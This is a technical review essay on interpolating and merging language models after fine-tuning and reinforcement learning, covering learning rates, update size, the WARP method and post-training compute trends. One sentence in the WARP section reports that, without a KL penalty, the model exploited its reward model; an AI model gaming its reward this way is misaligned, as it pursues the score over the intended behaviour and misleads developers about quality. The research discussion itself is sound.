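The parabola formula explains why noise can help. The loss at the midpoint between two siblings is c/8 below the average of their losses, where c is the curvature along the line between them. Suppose the siblings sit on opposite sides of a valley with h = 10, at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. Each has a loss of 0.05, and averaging their weights gives a model with a loss of zero. If they sit at 0.01 and −0.01 instead, averaging lowers the loss by only 0.0005.

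Low-rate siblings may gain little from interpolation because they are so alike, even though no barrier separates them. Zhang and colleagues found that siblings' internal features became less alike as the noise rose. In their ResNet-18 plots, the loss stayed flat between siblings at both low and high noise, and improved in the middle only at intermediate noise. The gain can therefore disappear at high noise before a barrier forms.

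The researchers found that models trained at larger learning rates were in sharper minima, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so flatter individual solutions don't seem to be the explanation. Lowering the rate at the end of training may contribute to this sharpness, because it raises the 2/η limit on sharpness.

These runs also used the same rate before and after the copies split, so a high rate could have helped by producing a better shared checkpoint. Experiments that start from a fixed pretrained model avoid this problem.

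### Language models and pretrained starts

Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer language models on simple children's stories using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. When the individual models in a pair had a loss of about 2.20, averaging them helped more at a learning rate of 10⁻³ than at 10⁻⁴. They also trained six-layer models on WikiText from independent random starts. Higher learning rates tended to lower the barriers between these models, but no average had a lower loss than the models it came from.

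In an experiment that started from a pretrained model, CLIP was fine-tuned on satellite images at seven learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Every model was trained until its training loss was close to zero, and pairs that differed only in random seed were then merged. The gain from merging was four times as large at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁶. However, the single models were worst at 10⁻⁴, and the best merged models came from a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so choosing the rate with the largest gain would have given a worse final model.

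The highest rate was also the highest at which training converged. For siblings trained on the same task, training itself failed before merging did.

Of these experiments, the closest to interpolating with the base is a test on ConvNeXt, another pretrained image classifier. The researchers added two siblings' task vectors to the pretrained weights and varied the coefficient. Higher learning rates made accuracy less sensitive to the coefficient, until the rate was so high that results became unstable. In a similar test on networks without separate pretraining, higher rates made accuracy more sensitive.

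### What happens when the rate decays

Both the peak learning rate and the rate at the time of the split matter. Zhang and colleagues compared a schedule that holds the rate constant until a final decay with a cosine schedule, which lowers it gradually throughout training. For the same amount of training, pairs from the constant-rate schedule merged better, especially when they split late, after the cosine rate had become small.

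Developers see a related effect when they average checkpoints from a single pretraining run. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, averaging recent checkpoints improved benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, but the advantage shrank once the rate began to fall. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaged constant-rate checkpoints could match models trained with a decaying rate, and *WSM* (2025) shows how to weight checkpoints so that their average imitates a given decay schedule. All three results fit the valley picture, because averaging and smaller steps both bring the weights closer to the bottom. But the checkpoints are neighbours on one training path, so the results are weak evidence about the much longer line from a base model to an aligned one.

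Lowering the learning rate during pretraining may make a model forget more when it is later fine-tuned. Rofin and colleagues found that base models became sharper as their pretraining rate fell, and that later checkpoints forgot more when fine-tuned at a high rate. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting rose suddenly when the decay began. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also reports that, in language models with 60 million weights, higher peak pretraining rates and shorter decay periods reduced later forgetting for a given amount of learning, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. A high learning rate in pretraining can therefore reduce later forgetting, even though a high rate in fine-tuning can increase it.

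### Mixing models trained at different rates

Zhang and colleagues also merged pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on two different satellite or aerial image tasks. They fine-tuned each model at several learning rates, merged every combination, and kept the best merging coefficient for each method. Pairs with similar, moderately high rates gave the best results. When both models were fine-tuned at 3 × 10⁻⁵, the merged model kept 85.9 percent of their accuracy with task arithmetic and 88.0 percent with TIES.

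Specialists trained at 10⁻⁴ merged worst with those trained at other rates. That rate also gave the largest gain for siblings on a single task, so compatibility between siblings doesn't predict compatibility across tasks. Differences in task vector length may explain part of the mismatch, since a much longer vector dominates when both share one coefficient. Tuning a separate coefficient for each specialist would test this.

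### A higher rate also changes the direction

Nikolich and colleagues found that a higher learning rate changes the direction of the update as well as its length, so a developer can't undo this just by choosing a smaller α. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct at rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, using LoRA on the attention layers only. Raising the rate tenfold made the update only about three times as long, and its cosine similarity to the lower-rate update was about 0.55.

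If the lower-rate update has length 1, the higher-rate update moves 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 units in the same direction and about 2.5 units in perpendicular directions. Interpolating from the higher-rate model back to the starting model therefore gets no closer to the lower-rate model than √(1 − 0.55²) = 0.84 units. That is only slightly closer than the starting model, which is 1 unit away.

A change of direction doesn't necessarily cause a barrier. Two runs with the same learning rate but different random seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest rate and 0.36 at the highest, mostly because LoRA starts from random matrices. Yet the loss halfway between two such runs was only 0.004 higher.

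The sweep doesn't include a longer run at a low rate, and such a run might also have changed direction. Rofin and colleagues come closer to that comparison by fine-tuning four models with a billion weights each at several constant rates and comparing them at the same training loss. The models trained at higher rates had forgotten more, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's.

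To find out why, the researchers interpolated between the weights before and after individual training steps. The change in representations grew roughly in proportion to step size, but the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a step of size s lowers the loss by s − ½s² and changes the representations by s. One step of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.375, while four steps of 0.1 lower it by 0.38 and change the representations by only 0.4 in total. Real steps interact, but the example shows why a long run with small steps can end in a different place from a short run with large ones.

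Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that low learning rates reduce forgetting but need substantially more training steps. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) extended low-rate training from two epochs to three, but performance on the new task still did not fully match what higher rates achieved in two.

### Interpolating back from two learning rates

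In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights to do medical calculations from patient notes. They used two learning rates, then interpolated the fine-tuned models back towards their starting points. (This is a different group from Lin, Lin and colleagues, who studied RLHF.) The table shows average scores across the three models. The general score covers instruction-following, mathematics and code, but excludes code for Gemma.

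| Model | Medical score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶ | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| Same model mixed with its start | 19.8 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Same model mixed with its start | 40.1 | 64.4 |

At the higher learning rate, mixing recovered 26 points of general ability and lost 16 points of medical ability. At the lower rate, it recovered 3 points and lost 34. The general score rose in all six mixes, so none of them scored below both endpoints on that measure.

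Still, for all three models, plain fine-tuning at the lower rate of 10⁻⁶ beat the mix from the higher rate on both scores. But the comparison includes only one mix per model and rate, and a mix closer to the fine-tuned model might have kept more of the medical skill.

Interpolation did worse in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, by Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They taught two models facts about invented authors and chose each method's settings by accuracy on this new task. They interpolated at α = 0.5.

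| Model | Method | New-task accuracy | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Plain fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mix with the start | 82.5 | −15.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Mix with the start | 80.8 | −20.2 |

Instruction-following fell most, by 37.8 points in the Qwen mix and 50.0 in the Llama mix. Interpolation may have broken down here, but the plain model in each pair may not be the fine-tuned endpoint of the mix's line. An update must be larger to keep the new facts at half strength, so choosing settings by new-task accuracy probably favoured a higher learning rate for the mixes. The fine-tuned models at the ends of those lines may have been even more damaged. Testing both endpoints and several mixes on the same line would show whether instruction-following dips between the endpoints.

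### Is there a safe range?

No single range of learning rates counts as large for every model. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ badly damaged general skills in the medical experiment, but the same rate gave Lin and colleagues the best trade-off when they taught mathematics to a code model. What counts as large also depends on the optimizer, the batch size and whether LoRA is used.

The size of the update is not a reliable warning either. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of weight change during fine-tuning and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot severely and runs that didn't. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the score on a tool-use task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of general ability. Lowering both by the same factor leaves the noise scale S unchanged, so S may not reflect the difference either. Developers need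 to test old skills directly when choosing a learning rate.

The evidence supports a preference for low learning rates more than a fixed cutoff. The safest choice is the lowest rate that still teaches the new behaviour well, followed by interpolation if old skills still need repair. Rates close to the point where training becomes unstable are risky, particularly for merging different tasks. But none of these experiments establishes that a high learning rate alone creates a barrier between a language model and the model it was fine-tuned from. Lee and colleagues' merge failed after they raised the rate fivefold, but those models had also trained on more data, so the failure can't be attributed to the rate alone.

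## Does long reinforcement learning break interpolation?

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually merge better than models trained with SFT, and interpolating back to the starting model has worked after runs of 9,000 steps. But most of the tested runs were short or used a very low learning rate, so they moved the weights very little and are weak evidence about much longer training.

### Merging after reinforcement learning

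In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, code, instruction-following, logic puzzles and document ranking, one set with SFT and another with GRPO. In GRPO, an on-policy method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers then merged the specialists in pairs. The table shows how much of a specialist's score on its own task was lost in merging, on average.

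| Merging method | SFT, as reported | SFT, recalculated | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 22% | 26% | 17% |
| Task arithmetic | 18% | 22% | 8.3% |
| TIES | 19% | 23% | 7.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19% | 23% | 7.1% |

Ren and colleagues mistakenly give the average of the five SFT specialists' scores as 61.5. The recalculated column uses the correct average, 65.1, which makes the advantage of reinforcement learning slightly larger than they reported.

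The pattern also held for two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE++, and for other model sizes. With TIES on the first three tasks, SFT specialists lost 17.6 percent at 3 billion weights, compared with 5.3 percent for GRPO. At 8 billion, the losses were 13.0 percent for SFT and 2.0 percent for GRPO. At 24 billion, the task scores imply losses of about 9 percent for SFT and almost nothing for GRPO.

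However, the comparison favors reinforcement learning. Before running GRPO, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on mathematics, code and instruction-following data so that it could earn useful rewards. All the GRPO specialists share this fine-tuning, and merging them preserves its effects. For example, if the fine-tuned model scored 60 on mathematics and GRPO raised this to 64.6, a merge that erased the entire gain from GRPO would lower the score by only 7 percent.

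The puzzle results fit this explanation, since the preparation did not include puzzles and merging lowered the GRPO puzzle specialist's score by 24 to 56 percent. The preparation did not include ranking either, but merging hardly affected ranking after either kind of training. Scores for the prepared model would show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning remains after a merge.

### Why the updates are smaller

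Ren and colleagues offer three explanations for why reinforcement learning causes less conflict: the model learns from its own answers, its updates shrink as it masters the task, and it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. To test the first, they measured the length of each update and added rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on answers the starting model wrote, to the comparison.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Instruction-following |
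|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

On mathematics, the SFT update is 8.3 times as long as the reinforcement learning update. Switching to the model's own answers accounts for a factor of about 2.8, which makes sense because those answers are already likely under the model and need smaller weight changes.

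The learning rate could explain much of the remaining factor of 3. SFT used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and reinforcement learning used 10⁻⁶. In the learning-rate sweep by Nikolich and colleagues, a tenfold higher rate made SFT updates about three times as long. If the same scaling applies here and rejection fine-tuning used the SFT rate, the fivefold difference would account for a factor of about 2.2.

Shorter updates also explain most of the evidence that reinforcement learning updates conflict less than SFT updates. Ren and colleagues multiply two task vectors weight by weight, keep the negative products, and take the length of the result as a "conflict norm". If the mathematics and code updates kept their directions but shrank from their SFT lengths to their reinforcement learning lengths, the conflict norm would fall by a factor of about 90.

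Another test has the same weakness. Moving an SFT specialist towards its merge with another specialist lowered its score, while moving a GRPO specialist towards its merge did not. But the GRPO specialist had a much shorter distance to move.

To test the third explanation, Ren and colleagues removed the influence of below-average answers from GRPO. Average performance on three tasks fell from 73.4 to 68.8, so these answers help the model learn. The effect on merging was less clear, because no merge in this test lost more than about 8 percent, with or without their influence.

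### Do the updates fade?

The second explanation matters most for long training, because if updates shrink toward zero on their own, a long run might end up barely further from its initial weights than a short one.

The update weights each answer by its advantage A, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Ren and colleagues prove that the average size of A is at most the standard deviation of the reward, and that it goes to zero as the model approaches the best possible reward. For a pass-or-fail task that the model solves with probability p, the average size of A is exactly 2p(1 − p).

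Many versions of GRPO also divide A by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ren and colleagues show that the average size still goes to zero, but much more slowly.

| Chance of solving the task | Average size of A | After dividing by the standard deviation | Root-mean-square after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 1 |

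The last column doesn't shrink, because dividing by the standard deviation fixes the root-mean-square at 1. As failures become rarer, each one gets a larger weight. When updates point in unrelated directions, the root-mean-square matters more than the average size because squared distances add.

Real training uses small groups of answers, which brings back some of the fading. If the model solves a task 99 percent of the time, a group of eight answers will be all correct 92 percent of the time, and an all-correct group contributes nothing. But some training recipes skip such groups and fill the batch with tasks where the model gives both right and wrong answers.

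The theorem also assumes that the reward approaches its maximum. If a model's success rate on a task levels off at one half, the average size of A stays at 0.5. Developers who replace mastered tasks with harder ones deliberately keep the success rate around this level, so there is no reason to expect the updates to shrink.

Shrinking advantages don't guarantee shrinking steps either. In the proof, each step is the gradient times a fixed learning rate, but Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If every gradient slowly shrank to a tenth of its size, Adam's steps would stay almost the same. Even steps that do shrink can add up without limit. If step n has length 1/n and all steps point the same way, the total distance is 5.2 after 100 steps and 9.8 after 10,000.

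The contrast with SFT is also weaker than Ren and colleagues suggest when they describe SFT as pushing equally hard even at convergence. Its gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so SFT also has smaller gradients on examples the model has learned.

Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ from the reference's. It limits how far the model's behaviour can drift, even if the advantages don't fade, and without it nothing pulls the model back once it has drifted. Ren and colleagues used a weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001.

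The plotted curves cover only about 120 training steps. The updates grew more slowly than in SFT, but the run is too short to show whether they stop growing.

### Small, sparse and nearly perpendicular updates

Nikolich and colleagues found an even larger difference in update size when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. After 600 steps of online GRPO, the update's length was 0.30, compared with 2.84 for SFT. The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.025. Both runs started from the same random LoRA matrices, so different initial matrices can't explain the low similarity.

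The update may be small partly because the model had little to learn. It solved 94.0 percent of school mathematics problems before GRPO and 93.7 percent after. On a competition with 30 problems, it went from five correct answers to six. Nikolich and colleagues did not interpolate between the online GRPO model and its starting point.

Reinforcement learning also leaves many weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven algorithms and ten models and found that training changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights, spread across nearly all the matrices. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 70 to 95 percent of weights stay the same after reinforcement learning, while 5 to 15 percent stay the same after SFT.

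Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on how precisely it is stored. The common bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes around 60 Adam steps in the same direction. If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, small steps can add up in that copy and eventually change the stored model. Otherwise, rounding removes each small step, however long training lasts.

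Some studies use a fixed cutoff instead. Ren and colleagues counted weights that moved by more than 10⁻⁵, which were 21 to 25 percent of all weights after reinforcement learning and 74 to 80 percent after SFT. Shrinking an update lowers this share even if its direction stays the same. Sparsity measured this way therefore adds little evidence beyond the update's length, and a longer run could push more weights over the cutoff.

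One experiment suggests that longer reinforcement learning doesn't always change many more weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a model with GRPO on four tasks in a row. The update's length grew from 1.00 after the first task to 1.84 after the fourth, but the share of weights within 10⁻⁵ of their starting values barely changed, from 88.0 to 87.7 percent. Most of the growth evidently came from weights that had already moved. Rounding could produce the same pattern by allowing only the smallest weights to change.

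Sparse updates also protect interpolation less than one might expect. Two unrelated updates that each change 20 percent of the weights would overlap on only about 4 percent of all weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found much more overlap than would occur by chance, even between runs with different data or algorithms. Sparsity gives no clear protection when interpolating between a single trained model and its starting point, because changing a few weights can still change a model's behaviour sharply.

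### Interpolating between GRPO and evolution strategies

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* tested interpolation directly. It trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and another with evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights. Both learned the same four tasks: arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. For each task, GRPO made 20 passes over 200 prompts and evolution strategies ran for 100 rounds. Neither method used a KL penalty.

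The two updates were nearly perpendicular. After the fourth task, the GRPO model was 1.84 units from the starting weights, while the other model was 173 units away. Yet at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the interpolated models' accuracy on every task was close to or above a straight line between the two models' scores.

Since the GRPO model is about 94 times closer to the starting weights, this line is nearly the same as the line from the starting model to the one trained with evolution strategies. The result is therefore weak evidence about GRPO, but good evidence that a very large update can still interpolate well, particularly if most of its movement is random and has little effect on the tasks.

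In a second, more relevant test, the researchers started from the original model, moved along the GRPO update, and measured accuracy on the training task. Accuracy rose quickly to the GRPO model's level, then fell soon after they moved past that model. So interpolation between the two models did not break down, at least for the skill that training had added. But the GRPO run was short and started from a model that had already been through post-training.

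Small updates sometimes caused large changes in behaviour. In one of three repetitions, GRPO training on chemistry shifted the model's answers on reading comprehension by 4.4 nats of KL divergence, compared with a median shift of 0.04.

### Code models trained with different tests

The longest runs without a KL penalty come from Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights to solve competitive programming problems, for between 4,000 and 8,000 steps. All runs in a given setting started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems, with different tests determining the reward. The loosest reward used only tests with short inputs, which a slow program could pass, while the strictest used every test.

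The strictest reward made programs faster, but more of them gave wrong answers. In repeated runs of the 32-billion-weight model, measured after 6,000 steps on hard problems, programs exceeded the time or memory limit 8.7 percent of the time under the strictest reward and 17.3 percent under a looser one. They failed for other reasons, mostly wrong answers, 49.0 percent of the time under the strictest reward and 37.5 percent under the looser one.

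Interpolating between a model trained with a loose reward (α = 0) and one trained with a strict reward (α = 1) reproduced this trade-off. As α increased, the mixed models gradually produced fewer slow programs and more incorrect ones, following the same curve as models trained separately with rewards of intermediate strictness. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the models increasingly ran out of tokens before giving a valid answer. The safe range was narrower for the 7-billion-weight model.

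The solve rate stayed flat, but the set of problems solved changed a lot with α. Across the full range that Zheng and colleagues tested, the models solved about 24 percent of hard problems at every value of α, 29 percent at none, and 47 percent at only some. With ten attempts per problem, luck probably accounts for part of this variation. But neighbouring values of α shared more than 80 percent of their solved problems, and the overlap fell steadily as the values grew further apart, so the set of solved problems seems to change gradually.

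Zheng and colleagues also built hybrids that took some layers from one model and the rest from the other, without blending them. Even these hybrids solved 33 to 37 percent of the hard problems and stayed on the same trade-off curve, so the two models must have remained highly compatible.

These are siblings, however, so the line between them doesn't test a return to the starting model. Suppose both runs learned a shared change s and each also learned something specific to its reward, u for the loose one and v for the strict one. The models on the line between them are

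θ(α) = θ_start + s + (1 − α)u + αv

Every interpolated model in the sibling experiment contains the full shared change s. Interpolating from the starting model to the strict one gives θ_start + α(s + v), which weakens s as well as v. The sibling experiment therefore can't detect any damage caused by applying only part of s.

### WARP: averaging at three stages

The closest existing test of interpolation after long reinforcement learning is *WARP*, by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024). They trained Google's Gemma 7B to give better answers in conversations, as judged by a reward model. They wanted a high reward with as little KL divergence from the SFT starting model as possible. Their method repeats three steps.

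**Averaging during training.** The KL penalty usually compares the model with its fixed starting point. WARP instead compares it with a running average of its own recent weights:

θ_avg ← 0.99·θ_avg + 0.01·θ

This average lags behind the current model by about 100 steps, so the reference moves away from the starting model as training continues. With a fixed reference and the same penalty strength, the reward levelled off early. With no penalty, the model exploited the reward model, and its KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps.

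**Spherical merging.** WARP trains two models from the same start, with the prompts in a different order, and merges their task vectors. For an angle Ω between τ₁ and τ₂, the merged task vector at the halfway point is

τ = [sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω]·(τ₁ + τ₂)

The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular. At 90 degrees, spherical merging gives each vector a coefficient of 0.71, which keeps the merged task vector at the original length. Plain averaging uses coefficients of 0.5, which would shorten it to 71 percent of that length.

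Spherically merging the two models produced a higher reward than either model alone, probably because each task vector combines a small useful change that both runs share with a much larger random part. Plain averaging keeps the shared part at full strength and shrinks the random part. Spherical merging keeps the random part at its original length and makes the shared part 1.41 times as strong.

WARP then interpolates back from the merged model (α = 1) towards the starting model (α = 0). The point at α = 0.3 becomes the starting model for the next round. The researchers ran five rounds with 9,000, 7,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 5,000 steps.

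### What WARP's curves show as training lengthens

Ramé and colleagues merged pairs of models after different amounts of training, up to 9,000 steps, and tested each merged model at α = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a given KL divergence, the mixes consistently had higher rewards than checkpoints from the training runs.

Longer training also improved the results at low KL divergence if the researchers chose a smaller α. If long training broke interpolation, the interpolated models should have become worse as the runs got longer. After 9,000 steps, the reward at intermediate values of α was still above a straight line between the rewards of the two endpoints, so there was no reward barrier between them.

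The KL divergence rose almost in proportion to α. For very small updates, it should rise with α², so these runs had probably moved beyond the range where the logits change only slightly, but interpolation still worked.

The curves track reward and KL divergence, but not the skills that alignment training tends to damage. Ramé and colleagues report that the reward model is reliable only near the starting model, so high scores further away may not mean better answers. The model at α = 1 is also a merge of two runs, so it may be easier to interpolate than the model from either run alone.

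The five rounds total 33,000 steps for each chain of runs, but they aren't equivalent to one run of that length because each new round keeps only 30 percent of the previous update. If all five updates had length 1 and were perpendicular, the final model would be √(4 × 0.3² + 1) = 1.17 units from the original start, compared with √5 = 2.24 if every update were kept in full. If they all pointed the same way, the distance would be 2.2 instead of 5. In side-by-side comparisons with Mistral's models, WARP's results improved until the third round and then levelled off.

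### How long is a long run?

Comparing runs by their number of steps is misleading because their learning rates differ so much. It is better to compare them by the earlier estimates of how far Adam moves the weights, which are η√D if the steps are unrelated and ηD if they all go in one direction.

| Study | Steps | Learning rate | Random-walk movement (× 10⁻⁵) | Steady movement (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
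| Ren and colleagues, plotted curves | 120 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 | 12 |
| Zheng and colleagues, longest runs | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 | 112 |
| Ramé and colleagues, first round | 9,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 | 900 |

If the steps are mostly unrelated, the code models moved about as far in 8,000 steps as the models in the merging study did in 120. Only WARP's runs moved much further.

The random-walk estimate seems reasonable for the merging study. An update of length 0.78 spread over 8 billion weights means a typical change of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, close to the predicted 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the same run continued for 9,000 steps without its updates shrinking, its length would grow to about 6.8, slightly more than the SFT update's 6.50. Longer training could therefore remove much of the size difference between SFT and reinforcement learning updates.

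Weight updates may not keep pointing in random directions over a long run. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that improves models by extending the change between early and late reinforcement learning checkpoints, which works only if training keeps moving in a fairly consistent direction. In the four-task GRPO experiment, by contrast, the squared distance from the start grew from 1.00 to 3.39. That is close to the 4 that four equal perpendicular updates would give, and far below the 16 that four equal updates in the same direction would give. Changing the task each time may have kept the updates from pointing the same way.

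### Resetting the reference model

In long runs, a KL penalty with a fixed reference eventually limits learning. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference with the current model, which resets the penalty to zero and lets the model move further. WARP updates the reference continuously by using a running average of the model's weights.

After a reset, the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model. If the model moves one unit between resets, ten moves could leave it from about 3 units away (if the moves are orthogonal) to 10 (if they all point the same way). A low KL divergence on the training dashboard would therefore not show whether interpolation back to the original model still works.

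### The missing experiment

None of these studies repeats a full α sweep at successive checkpoints of one uninterrupted run lasting thousands of steps, testing old skills as well as reward. The claim that interpolation collapses after long reinforcement learning is therefore a conjecture. WARP's results are evidence against a collapse within 9,000 steps, at least for reward.

To test this directly, researchers could train one model for at least 16,000 steps at a constant learning rate, adding harder tasks as it masters the old ones. They would save checkpoints at high numerical precision after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps. They would then interpolate every weight between each checkpoint and the model from just before reinforcement learning, and measure reward, old skills, safety, answer length and formatting. Formatting matters because a missing marker can look like a lost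 skill, as it did on the Instruct-to-Thinking line.

Researchers should repeat the sweep with the pretrained base model at α = 0. After a short reinforcement learning run, most of the distance between the base and final weights probably comes from the earlier SFT stage, so a breakdown in interpolation between them might have little to do with reinforcement learning.

Three versions of the run would separate the main explanations: one with no KL penalty, one with a fixed reference, and one that resets its reference every 1,000 steps. An SFT run stopped at the same distance from the initial weights would show whether reinforcement learning disrupts interpolation less than SFT at that distance or simply moves the weights less. If long training causes the barrier, it should appear at the later checkpoints and grow from one to the next. If the barrier depends only on distance, the SFT model should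 have a similar one.

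## Do the limits tighten as post-training compute grows?

Extra post-training compute makes interpolation harder only if it moves the weights further from the base or leaves the developer with more specialist models to merge. Much of the recent growth in compute goes to other things, such as longer answers, and larger models seem to merge more easily than small ones. Nobody appears to have scaled up a single training recipe and tested interpolation at each scale, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

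### How much compute goes into post-training?

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Pretraining's share fell from 67 percent at the start of 2024 to 7 percent at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5 to 55 percent. The rest went to other workloads, such as serving users. These are an outside firm's figures, and those for the later quarters are estimates.

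Epoch AI, a research group, judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably spent less than 10 percent as much compute on training its o1 model to reason as on pretraining GPT-4o. Compute for reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months, or 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could grow that fast only while the starting amount was small. If post-training already takes 55 percent of all compute, its share can't double again, so from here post-training compute can grow only slightly faster than the total.

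Company-wide shares are also a poor guide to how long any one model trains, because they include experiments, abandoned runs and specialist models that developers train separately. For example, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to scale post-training, where extra spending brought better returns, but couldn't yet scale it to GPT-4.5's level. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5.

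Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports second-hand that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

Research on how best to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning gives no firm forecast of reinforcement learning's share. In a scaling study with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

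### What does the extra compute buy?

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating answers, scoring them and updating the weights, and only the updates change the model.

By the usual approximation, generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes about six. Generation can still take more chip time, because chips generate text inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and SFT. If generation ran at 5 percent and training at 30 percent, generation would take two thirds of the chip time, even if the developer trained on every answer.

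Answers are also getting longer. Lambert shows data from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, where the median attempt at a software-engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns, compared with 2 minutes and one turn for instruction-following. Grading the answers with language models adds to the compute needed, as does safety monitoring, which OpenAI put at about 20 percent of the compute for the generation it monitors.

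The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a pass-or-fail task near the limit of a model's abilities can require more than a million generated tokens and provide less than one bit of information. Per unit of compute, that is roughly a millionth of what pretraining provides. The weights may still move substantially, because Adam takes steps of about the same size whether its gradients are mostly signal or mostly noise.

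The next table applies the earlier estimates of how far Adam moves a typical weight, assuming that the learning rate stays the same.

| What grows tenfold | Movement per weight if steps are unrelated | If all steps point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training steps | 3.2 times as far | 10 times as far |
| Answers generated for each step | no change | no change |
| Length of each answer | no change | no change |
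| Grading and monitoring | no change | no change |
| Number of weights in the model | no change | no change |

The "no change" entries are approximate. With more answers per step, each gradient is less noisy, so successive steps may point in more similar directions and move the weights further. Developers also often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which makes each step larger.

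Fresh data gives the model more to learn than repeated examples do, so the updates may keep a steady direction for longer, although fresh data doesn't lengthen the individual steps either. Extra training stages add more updates, which can also take the model further from the base.

### Why might the limits tighten?

Some of the new compute does go to more training steps, which can move models further apart. Song and Zheng show that the loss of two sibling models' average can exceed the mean of their two losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between them, where L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples this bound, though the actual damage may not rise.

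Post-training may also come to resemble continued pretraining, which moved the Qwen2.5 Coder and Math models much further from their base than ordinary instruction tuning did. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), for example, each specialist can go through its own combination of large-scale SFT and reinforcement learning. Results from light instruction tuning may not apply to a model aligned with hundreds of billions of tokens.

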